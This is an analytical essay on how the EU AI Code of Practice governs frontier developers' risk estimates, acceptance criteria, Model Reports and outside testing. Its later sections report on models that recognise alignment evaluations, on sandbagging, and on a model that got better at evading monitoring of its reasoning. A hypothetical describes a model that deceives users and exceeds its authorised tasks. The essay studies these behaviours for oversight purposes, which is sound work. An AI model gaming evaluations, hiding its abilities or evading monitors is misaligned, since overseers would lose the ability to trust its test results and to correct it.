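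Another objection is that manipulation does not belong with risks such as biological weapons, because it tends to cause harm more slowly and society has time to respond. Google DeepMind uses both points to argue against costly security measures for highly manipulative models. Anthropic's compliance framework covers manipulation, but the company seems to rank it below other risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company's proposal for regulation names four catastrophic risks, which do not include manipulation: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research.

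The second objection is wrong because the Code covers systemic risk, which is broader than catastrophe. The AI Act defines systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Someone who used a model to swing an election might do such harm without killing anyone or destroying property. Ranking manipulation below biological weapons is reasonable, but a signatory can express that ranking in its risk estimates.

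The measurement problem is more serious, though researchers have begun to work on it. Google DeepMind told Axios that it had developed new evaluations of manipulation that include human participants. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed persuasion and manipulation as one of five frontier risks. Tests like these can show how persuasive a model is, but it takes a further step to estimate how likely someone is to use it in a harmful campaign and how much the campaign would achieve.

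OpenAI prefers monitoring, but it still has to estimate the risk of manipulation. Commitment 3 requires companies to monitor as well as test, and Measure 3.4 requires them to use what they learn from monitoring. A company that has caught people using its earlier models for influence operations knows something about how often people try this and how much they achieve. It could use that knowledge to estimate the risk from its next model, giving a wide range because manipulation is hard to measure.

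### Whether "moderate" is enough

Measure 3.4 allows a company to give a rough estimate, expressed in numbers, words or both. The Code's examples are a single qualitative score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and ranges of percentages and euros. Campos gives a semi-quantitative example: a 1 to 10% chance that someone misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people.

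The form of the estimate is therefore easy to get right, but the company must also use state-of-the-art estimation methods and take into account its scenarios, tests and other information. A company that writes "moderate" without doing this work has not met the duty, and the AI Office can ask for its records. The Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a method that is good enough today may not be good enough later. For instance, if numerical methods for estimating cyber risk become established, a company will find it harder to defend a one-word estimate.

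A regulator learns little from a one-word risk estimate, even one based on good analysis. The word doesn't distinguish a likely but limited harm from an unlikely disaster, and the Code sets no common scale, so one company's "moderate" could be another's "high". Such an estimate is also nearly impossible to prove wrong. By contrast, if Company B in the invented example reported an estimate of one extra attack every ten years, the AI Office could question its assumption of 20 attempts a year and later compare that assumption with the number of attempts found through monitoring.

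Numerical estimates can mislead too, since assuming 200 attempts a year instead of 20 would multiply Company B's risk by ten. Companies could show that uncertainty by giving a range and stating their assumptions, but current public frameworks don't commit them to doing so. OpenAI says it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable" using tiers that describe what a model can do. On their own, these tiers don't give a probability or severity, so they are less informative than the Code's matrix of words. Google DeepMind considers the likelihood and consequences of misuse once a model reaches one of the company's capability levels. Below those levels, it considers the risk acceptable because the model should lack the necessary abilities. Anthropic promises an overall assessment of the level of risk in its regular risk reports, which comes closest to the Code's qualitative score.

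## Criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable

After estimating a risk, a company must still decide whether it is low enough to release the model. In the invented example above, Company B expected its model to cause one extra cyberattack every ten years, and it would have to decide whether that is too many. Commitment 4 of the safety chapter governs this decision. Measure 4.1 covers the criteria for the decision, and Measure 4.2 covers what the company must do after applying them.

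### From tiers to a decision

Measure 4.1 starts with risk tiers, the measurable levels of capability described earlier. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so that the company plans for a more dangerous model before building one. The August 2025 version of METR's example framework points out that a company whose models have already reached its biological tier needs a second, higher one. A company may use other criteria only if tiers don't suit the risk and the risk isn't one of the four the Code specifies.

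The company must also describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It might, for example, release models below Tier 2 with ordinary safeguards, offer Tier 2 models only to vetted customers, and never release a Tier 3 model. Under a rule like this, the company may still sell a model that reaches a new tier, but with stronger safeguards.

The company must then justify its rule by explaining how the rule keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The overall risk needs a separate judgement because several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. For example, if a model carries four independent risks, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 3.9%. A company that accepts 1% for each risk might not accept 3.9% for the model. The Code has no formula for combining risks, and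 its glossary does not define "acceptable".

When the company applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for three kinds of error or change:

- the model may become more dangerous after the assessment, for instance because its capabilities improve;
- the assessment may be wrong, because the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do or because similar assessments have been wrong before;
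- the safeguards may fail, because people or the model itself get around them.

A company that looks for a qualified outside evaluator and can't find one must count the missing evaluation as a further uncertainty.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, using or selling a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must add safeguards, assess the risks again and, where necessary, withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

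### A worked example of the margin

In an invented example, a company's tier for cyber offence begins at a score of 60% on a set of hacking challenges, and its new model scores 48%. Users with better prompts and tools have got up to 10 points more out of the company's models than its own testers did. The company also expects updates to add 5 points before the next assessment.

| | |
|---|---|
| Measured score | 48% |
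| Allowance for under-elicitation | 10 points |
| Allowance for later gains | 5 points |
| Adjusted score | 63% |
| Start of the tier | 60% |

The measured score is 12 points below the tier, but the adjusted score is 3 points above it, so the company must treat the model as having reached the tier. It must then either apply the safeguards it promised for that tier or withhold the model.

The company could also test the model more thoroughly. If a stronger team of testers got 51%, and the company could show that they had missed at most 3 points, the adjusted score would be 59% and the model would stay below the tier. The company can't shrink the allowance just because the result is inconvenient, since it has to explain its margins to the AI Office in the Model Report.

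The allowance for failing safeguards matters once a model has crossed a tier and the case for release depends on those safeguards. If a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests in tests, the company might assume it will block only 95% once attackers have had time to work on it. Five harmful requests in a hundred would then get through instead of one, and the estimated harm could rise fivefold.

A company could set the margin as a number of points or, as some already do, treat every doubtful case as having crossed the threshold.

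### Whether such criteria were missing before the Code

In his July 2025 AI Frontiers article, Papadatos listed risk tiers among the Code's advances over existing practice. He wrote that companies would now have to decide in advance which capabilities were unacceptable, "rather than use their discretion around the time of model deployment".

Leading developers already had acceptance criteria in the Code's sense in 2023, though these were incomplete. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy defined capability levels and the safeguards needed at each to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. OpenAI's first framework, from the same year, graded risks from Low to Critical and treated models with Medium risk as fit for release.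 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes capability thresholds as the most common form of such criteria in frontier AI.

Papadatos's claim is stronger if it is about the justification. Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies had shown that their thresholds and safeguards together kept the remaining risk within a stated tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it gave reasons for the level of security it recommended at each threshold. OpenAI and Meta scored 25%, and half of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. OpenAI used threat modelling to decide whether its safeguards were sufficient but gave few details. Meta committed to reducing risks to "moderate" levels but did not define "moderate".

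The frameworks contained even less on overall risk. When Anthropic introduced reports on capabilities and safeguards in October 2024, it expected them to give decision-makers a better picture of "the overall level of risk". OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the risks that remained after safeguards. In version 3.0 of its framework, published about ten weeks after the Code, Google DeepMind promised to assess risk "holistically" but specified no method. These passages show that the companies meant to consider overall risk, but none gives a rule for deciding whether it is acceptable.

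Anthropic introduced a numerical safety margin almost two years before the Code made margins a requirement, but had dropped it by then. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the 2023 version provided for a 6× buffer between current models and the next capability threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities, and with a requirement to show that a model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds.

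Other companies applied a margin in practice. METR notes that in 2025 the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think each decided that their model might have reached the company's threshold for biological weapons, and added the corresponding safeguards without waiting for proof. Meta's rule was less cautious, since its threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that fell just short of that, or matched one already available, would not have met the threshold.

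Companies therefore had acceptance criteria before the Code, in the form of thresholds, some of which allowed for error. They mostly lacked a reasoned case for where they set those thresholds and a way to judge the risks as a whole.

### The scores on risk tolerance

The low scores for risk tolerance in the SaferAI study do not necessarily contradict this, because they combine several criteria on which the companies did very differently. Meta scored highest, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%.

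Companies did best at describing in words what they wanted to prevent. Meta scored 75% here for listing catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI scored 50% for setting a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure, although it set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

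No company scored above 10% for combining severity with probability. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. A company could adopt that definition whether it accepted a 1% chance or a 0.001% chance. The companies also scored close to zero on the process for setting a tolerance, such as asking the public or outside experts how much risk is tolerable.

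The Code requires neither a probability nor a public consultation, but the low scores help explain why the justifications were so thin. A company can't easily argue that its thresholds keep a risk acceptable if it has never even roughly estimated how much risk it accepts.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework only partly met the Code's requirement for acceptance criteria on loss of control. Loss of control is a specified risk under the Code, so a signatory must have tiers for it and a rule for using them. Google DeepMind had criteria for automated AI research, which is one part of this risk. But misalignment is another way loss of control can arise under the Code, and Google DeepMind wrote of its thresholds for misaligned models that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria", explaining that these thresholds were exploratory.

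### What current versions contain

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 follows Commitment 4 closely in form. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has moved away from that approach, and the company addresses the Code mainly in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The table compares OpenAI's document with version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, to show how the two companies now think about acceptable risk. It does not measure Anthropic's compliance with the Code.

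| Element of Measures 4.1 and 4.2 | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Three each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control; none described for manipulation | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research |
| How the company measures them | Tests with score levels set in advance, then a judgement on all the evidence | No tests fixed in advance |
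| Overall risk | Reviews each category; no method for combining them | Requires an overall assessment in each risk report |
| Safety margin | "Appropriate safety margins", without figures | No fixed buffer |
| Condition for going ahead | Remaining risk within acceptable levels | An argument that benefits justify the risks; some promises depend on competitors |

OpenAI has the clearest gap. The Code requires risk tiers for manipulation, but OpenAI's section on manipulation refers to "this risk tier" without describing one. The AI Office's unredacted copy could contain a provisional tier, but it would be odd for OpenAI to publish three tables of tiers and withhold only the fourth.

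OpenAI handles uncertainty better. It treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has counted models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. This provides a safety margin, but its size is unclear because OpenAI does not explain in the public document how much evidence it needs to rule out a crossing.

Outsiders can only partly measure whether a model has reached a tier. Tier 2 for cyber offence covers models that give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". OpenAI turns such descriptions into score levels for its tests but does not include the levels in the document. A company could be more specific. In METR's example, one tier for loss of control begins when a model succeeds half the time on machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or can more than double researchers' speed.

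Anthropic argues that it can't yet specify in much detail, in advance, which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead asks for "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Such an argument can include evidence that a fixed test would miss, but Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good one. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably in part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

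The published criteria are vaguest about how well safeguards must work. In the SaferAI study, none of the twelve companies scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard that safeguards on a released model must meet, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. This matters more as models improve. While a model is clearly below a tier, the company can argue that the risk is acceptable because of what the model can't do. Once the model has crossed the tier, that argument depends on how well the safeguards work. METR's draft gives a demanding example for biological weapons, in which thousands of hours of attempts must fail to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past all the safeguards.

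### Relaxing safeguards because a rival has

Several frameworks let a developer change its standards in response to competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

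Anthropic had a provision similar to OpenAI's. Version 2.2 of its policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones reached the same capabilities, since "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Google DeepMind had no such provision in version 2.0 of its framework but added one in version 3.0, according to Stelling and colleagues.

The best argument for these clauses is that a company that stops alone may not make anyone safer. Anthropic gives this as its main reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. If careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If it has a clear lead, it promises to delay a highly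 capable model until it can make a strong case for safety. If all its competitors can make such a case, it promises to match their level of protection. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" pausing but does not commit to it.

Small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose each new model increases the total risk by 10%, and each developer considers that acceptable because its rivals already cause most of the risk. After five releases, the total is 61% higher. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic, in which risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it.

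How a rival clause fits with the Code depends on what the company changes under it. A company can properly take a rival's release into account when it estimates risk. In the earlier example, 5% of the attempts that got past Company B's safeguards caused an attack that would not otherwise have happened. If criminals could already use an equally good model with no safeguards, that share might fall to 1%, and Company B's expected extra attacks would fall from one every ten years to one every 50 years.

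Measure 4.2 has no exception for competition, so a signatory that wanted to lower its standard and accept more risk would have to revise its Framework and justify the new criteria as keeping the risk acceptable. A rival's carelessness does not justify them. OpenAI's condition about overall risk comes closer to a justification, but it appears to measure the increase in risk from a situation that the rival has already made worse.

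The Code also allows comparison with other models, but on much stricter terms than the developers' frameworks that allow it. A company may skip some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code or have passed a full assessment. The company must also know it well, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, which rules out a rival's poorly protected model.

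Even so, companies' estimates of the extra risk they add can hide a gradual rise in total risk. If five companies each assume that criminals could use the other four companies' models, all five can report almost no extra risk from a harm that they jointly make possible. Anthropic's current policy sensibly requires its risk reports to analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and to disclose when that risk is significant even if Anthropic's own contribution is small. The AI Office could reasonably ask every signatory to report both the absolute risk and its own contribution.

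The section on acceptable risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not repeat the rival clause from the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. As a signatory of the Code, OpenAI can't rely on the older document to accept a risk that its EU criteria rule out.

### Whether benefits can outweigh the risks

xAI's framework of August 2025 raises a different difficulty, because it allows for the possibility that a model's benefits outweigh the risks that tests have measured. Its promise to shut down a system is also limited to risks that are "material and unjustifiable", and even then xAI only "may" do so. Anthropic's risk reports likewise have to explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

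Some benefits reduce the risk itself. If Company B's model also helped hospitals find and fix weaknesses in their networks, it might prevent more attacks than it caused. Counting those prevented attacks would make the risk estimate more accurate, as long as the company had evidence for them.

Accepting a risk because of unrelated benefits is harder to justify, as when a company argues that faster drug discovery makes up for a greater chance of cyberattacks. Measure 4.1 doesn't mention benefits. People accept some risks because of what they gain, so a company could argue for including benefits in its criteria, but it would have to describe in advance how it would weigh them. If it appealed to benefits only after a model had exceeded the acceptable level of risk, it would have the discretion over release that the tiers are meant to remove. A company that expects to profit from a model is also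 badly placed to judge whether other people should bear the risk.

### Holding back a finished model

Suppose a developer cancels the release of a finished model because tests show that it often deceives users and exceeds its authorised tasks. If those risks are unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to withhold the model. But a developer whose tiers were defined by capabilities alone might have missed the problem.

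OpenAI's published tiers for loss of control, for instance, mainly describe what a model can do, such as evade detection, while the problems in this example concern what the model tends to do. A model may be able to deceive people but rarely do so, or it may deceive them often but clumsily. A developer with tiers like these would need a further standard to justify its decision.

The Code lets companies include such tendencies in their tiers, and the example suggests that they should. If a company published a tier based partly on how often a model deceives users or exceeds its permissions, outsiders could compare a decision of this kind with that tier.

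A company that shelves a release might still use the model internally. Measure 4.2 covers both development and use, and the glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory. But Papadatos argues that models kept entirely inside a company fall outside the Code, because the AI Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. He considers this a crucial gap for loss of control, since a misaligned model could do much of its damage inside the developer's own systems. The wording of Measure 4.2 doesn't settle whether the Code still applies to a model that a company prepared for release and then withheld.

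### The objection that companies set their own limits

The most serious criticism of Commitment 4 is that it lets the companies that create the risk decide how much of it is acceptable. Papadatos contrasts this with US aviation, where the regulator sets the limit rather than the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. For a fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year, that limit would equal about one such accident every 33 years.

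Papadatos also gives the usual reply that AI risk management is too young for regulators to set such limits for every risk. The invented figures for Company B show why. Suppose the AI Office allowed a model to cause at most one extra attack every five years. Company B would expect one attack every ten years if there were 20 serious attempts at misuse a year, and would pass, but it would expect one every year if there were 200 attempts, and would fail. If nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, even a precise limit can't settle whether the risk is acceptable. Aviation, by contrast, has long records of how parts fail, and its designs change slowly. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* observes, most mature safety-critical industries judge their systems within a stable baseline, which frontier AI lacks.

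This is a good argument against requiring a numerical limit on accidents, but it doesn't justify leaving everything else to the companies. The AI Office could encourage common tests, a common score at which a tier begins, or a minimum safety margin without knowing the probability of a disaster. Regulators would have to update these as models changed, and companies might train their models to do well on a known test. Common standards would still make it possible to compare what different companies consider acceptable, which the Code does not currently ensure.

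The Code limits the companies' discretion by requiring tiers and margins to be "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. For example, a company whose only unreached cyber tier started at the ability to disable every electricity grid in Europe could hardly argue that everything below that level was acceptable. How much this requirement protects the public depends on whether the AI Office is willing to reject weak justifications, and two signatories with quite different risk tolerances could still both satisfy the Office.

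## Model Reports compared with system cards

Commitment 7 of the Code requires a company to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, which sets out its case for releasing a particular model. The closest public equivalent is the system card that developers publish with a new model. Papadatos, writing in AI Frontiers, described the two as similar, and they overlap heavily on test results. But a company decides what to put in a system card, while the Code lists what a Model Report must contain, and the regulator can ask for more.

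### What a Model Report must contain

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the AI Office's text require the following:

- **The model:** its architecture, training, capabilities and versions, how people have used it and are expected to, and how the company intends it to behave, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message).
- **Reasons for proceeding:** a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the safety margins used, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and how the company made its decision.
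- **Risk assessment:** the risk modelling and estimates, all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
- **Safeguards:** the safety mitigations and their limitations, the Security Goal and the security measures that meet it.
- **Plans:** how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, how future models may differ, and what new safeguards it will add.
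- **Outside reports:** available reports from external evaluators, and the reasons for choosing those evaluators or for having none.
- **Changes in the risk landscape:** developments that affect risk management more widely, such as a new training technique or a model whose reasoning is harder for people to read.

A justification is easier to check later if the company states what would make it fail. Suppose a company justifies releasing a model on the grounds that its filter blocks 99% of harmful requests. It might state that the justification would fail if a new jailbreak cut that figure to 90%. If this happened, the company would have to update its report.

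Five samples can show what a test looks like, but they are unlikely to include rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, five random samples have about a 10% chance of including a case, and it would take about 150 to raise that chance to 95%. The company must provide any run that materially affects its understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more samples.

A Model Report must also explain how the company scored its evaluations, which can matter as much as the results. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the task as completed, assuming the model could have done it.

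Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. OpenAI's rule counts refusals as successes, which gives a score of 70%. Counting them as failures gives 40%, and leaving them out gives 57%. If a risk tier began at 60%, the model would reach it only under OpenAI's rule.

OpenAI chose the cautious rule. Martino Lena objects that companies don't have to identify such choices as value judgements, and she proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of where they arise. The Code already covers part of this problem, since the AI Office would see the scoring rule. A company could make the choice clearer by also reporting the score under the other rules.

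### When the report is due

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It may redact only what national security law requires. The Code doesn't require the signatory to get the Office's approval before release, or to give the Office time to study the report first.

The company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. For a model released on Tuesday 17 November 2026, the full report would be due by Tuesday 8 December. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and any changes in the risk landscape, but not necessarily the full test results. The Office could therefore have the company's argument for three weeks without most of the evidence. The company must still complete the risk assessment before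 release.

After release, the company must update its Model Report within a reasonable time if something materially undermines the report's justification, such as a serious incident or a large gain in capability. If the company is changing the model, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. It must give the AI Office access to any update within five business days after the update is confirmed.

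For its most capable models, a company must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer compared with a reference model. This deadline will seldom matter to the fastest developers, because their new releases will usually require a new or updated report sooner. Anthropic, for example, published cards for new flagship models on 1 September and 9 November 2026, and OpenAI did so on 3 September and 17 November.

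### What public system cards contain

When the Code appeared, developers were publishing system cards inconsistently and many omitted safety tests, as Papadatos said. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Google had still not published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a week after a spokesperson had described one as "forthcoming". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found more than ten evaluations of biological and chemical risk in Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus card, but none for DeepSeek's R1.

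The leading developers' system cards are now much closer to a Model Report. The table uses Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It marks an item "present" if the card addresses it, whether or not its treatment would satisfy the Code, and "unclear" if the card's summary and section headings don't show whether the item is there.

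| Item in a Model Report | Anthropic, 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model and its training | Partial: training data in general terms | Present |
| Use inside the company | Present | Present |
| Why the risks are acceptable | Partial: fuller argument in a separate risk report | Partial: thresholds reached and safeguards applied |
| Conditions under which the reasons would fail | Unclear | Unclear |
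| How the company decided to proceed | Partial: outside testers' input contributes | Unclear |
| Evaluation results | Present | Present |
| Five random samples per evaluation | Unclear | Unclear |
| Safety mitigations and their limitations | Present | Present |
| Security measures | Unclear | Present |
| Reports from outside evaluators | Partial: findings included in the card | Partial: findings included in the card |
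| Plans for the next six months | Unclear | Unclear |
| Changes in the risk landscape | Partial: signs that the model may be harder to monitor | Partial: monitoring of the model's reasoning |

The system cards are strongest on evaluations and safeguards and weaker on the reasons for release. For example, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold on harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the model's scores were too close to the test's maximum and the people it tried to manipulate were simulated.

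Both criticisms of the test are fair, but neither shows that the model is below the tier. A model that scores near the ceiling may even be more capable than the test can measure. In a Model Report, Anthropic would have to explain why the risk is acceptable despite this uncertainty, and how its safety margin allows for it.

Google DeepMind's public documents are harder to compare. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes model cards as a source of "essential information", but the company also published a separate report in November 2025 on how its Frontier Safety Framework applies to Gemini 3 Pro. In that report, the company says it built its CBRN scenarios from literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own judgement. It called the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain" but used them to decide which scenarios mattered most.

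That covers part of the risk modelling and estimation that a Model Report requires, so someone who read only the model card could wrongly report that it is missing. Both Google documents are also at least six months older than the other two companies' cards, so marking them all in the same table would compare different periods as well as different companies.

### What the confidential report may add

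Companies have good reasons to leave some of the unclear items out of a public card. Random samples from a test on biological weapons could contain usable instructions. Security details could help attackers, and plans for the next six months could help competitors. Measure 10.2 allows companies to remove such material from public summaries, so the AI Office may have all of it even if the public card does not.

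Anthropic may also have put some of the missing material in other documents. Its system card refers to a risk report from August 2026, which the public can read only in redacted form. The Code lets a company refer to information it has already given the AI Office instead of repeating it in the Model Report.

Developers have less reason to keep the conditions for failure confidential, because publishing them would seldom help an attacker and outsiders could notice when one had been met. The Code doesn't require developers to publish them, because the public summary of a Model Report need only describe the assessment results and mitigations at a high level.

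OpenAI came close to publishing such a condition in September 2026. It acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to Martino Lena, added that it would not accept a further loss of monitorability.

In November, OpenAI reported that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning (recounted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Whether this broke OpenAI's promise depends on which tests count and how large a decline in monitorability matters, both of which a useful condition would specify in advance.

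### Testing by outsiders

Appendix 3.5 requires a company to have qualified outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The company can omit outside tests only if the model counts as similarly safe or safer compared with a reference model, or if the company searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days.

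An independent evaluator must not depend on the company financially or operationally, and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. The company must give evaluators adequate information, computing power and access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The benchmark of 20 business days applies to both these evaluators and the company's own testers, but it is not a fixed minimum.

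Measure 3.5 requires further outside testing after release. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, its written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as similarly safe or safer are again exempt. Companies must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Companies may normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

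The Future of Life Institute's table from November 2025 shows how eight companies handled testing before release. Some of its information, including everything about xAI and Z.ai, comes from the companies' own answers to a survey.

| Model | Outside testers | Longest access for any tester | Publication of findings | Finished before broad internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Not stated | After company review | Not stated |
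| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Nine named organisations | 2 to 3 weeks | Company approval needed for pre-release tests | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Not named | 3 to 5 weeks | Google DeepMind wrote the reports internally | Not stated |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Not named | More than 5 weeks | After company review | Yes |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | A Chinese state research academy | Not stated | No approval needed after release | Yes |
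| Llama 4 (Meta), R1 (DeepSeek), Qwen3-Max (Alibaba Cloud) | None mentioned | – | – | – |

OpenAI had the longest list of testers but gave none of them four weeks of continuous access. xAI reported more than five weeks of access but did not name its testers, so outsiders can't check their qualifications or independence. Anthropic's two named testers looked at misalignment, which bears on loss of control. To meet Appendix 3.5, Anthropic would also have needed outside tests for the other three specified risks.

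The table shows that outside testing was already common among leading developers. The Code's main additions are tests for every systemic risk, enough time to do them, and independent evaluators. The table doesn't show that any of these companies broke the Code, since several of the models came out before the AI Act's duties took effect in August 2025.

Testing time could still fall short of the benchmark in late 2026. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had 15 weekdays between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivering its final report on 13 November (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It received updated versions of the model only on 6 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

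The short period may still meet the Code, because the time needed depends partly on how new the test method is, and SecureBio had already tested earlier OpenAI models. SecureBio also had good access, since it could test an unreleased version with no biological safeguards.

SecureBio also found that an early version of the model, with OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the change added a second layer of protection.

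Anthropic's recent practice raises questions about the independence and timing of external evaluation. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 without payment, which supports its financial independence. METR signed off on the published summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text first. That ability to edit is harder to reconcile with freedom from the company's control, though METR could have refused to sign off. METR's observations also date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model, and concern an early version.

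The Code doesn't entitle any particular organisation to test a model. A signatory can leave one out if other qualified evaluators cover the risks, but it must explain its choice of evaluators in the Model Report. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute did test Mythos 5.2.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a long, independent test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

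A model's suspicion that it is being tested invalidates a result only if it changes how the model behaves. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time otherwise. If it is suspicious in 90% of test cases but only 10% of ordinary ones, it will misbehave in 1.4% of test cases and 4.6% of ordinary ones. Repeating the test would measure the 1.4% more precisely without bringing it closer to 4.6%.

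A model can also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The company might then place the model in too low a risk tier. The Code addresses both problems by requiring that results hold outside the test and that companies use state-of-the-art methods to minimise deception by the model.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested shapes a substantive choice, by examining transcripts together with signals from inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous author cheema (2026), gives the rate as 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are better evidence about the tests' validity than the institute's 96%, which counts cases where the model merely considered that it might be in a test.

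Cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. This is a serious omission from a case for release, because without such an estimate a company can't easily say how large its safety margin should be. A company could estimate the effect by suppressing the awareness or making the tests more realistic, then measuring how much the behaviour changes.

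OpenAI tried the second approach with GPT-6 Astra, running a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own use of Codex, its coding agent. The model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests based on real work should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but they don't prove that it took the tasks to be real.

### Models used only inside a company

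Papadatos's view that purely internal models fall outside the Code is hard to reconcile with some of its wording. Measure 4.2 covers development and a signatory's own use, and other parts of the Code require companies to assess models at trigger points during development and to protect unreleased model weights.

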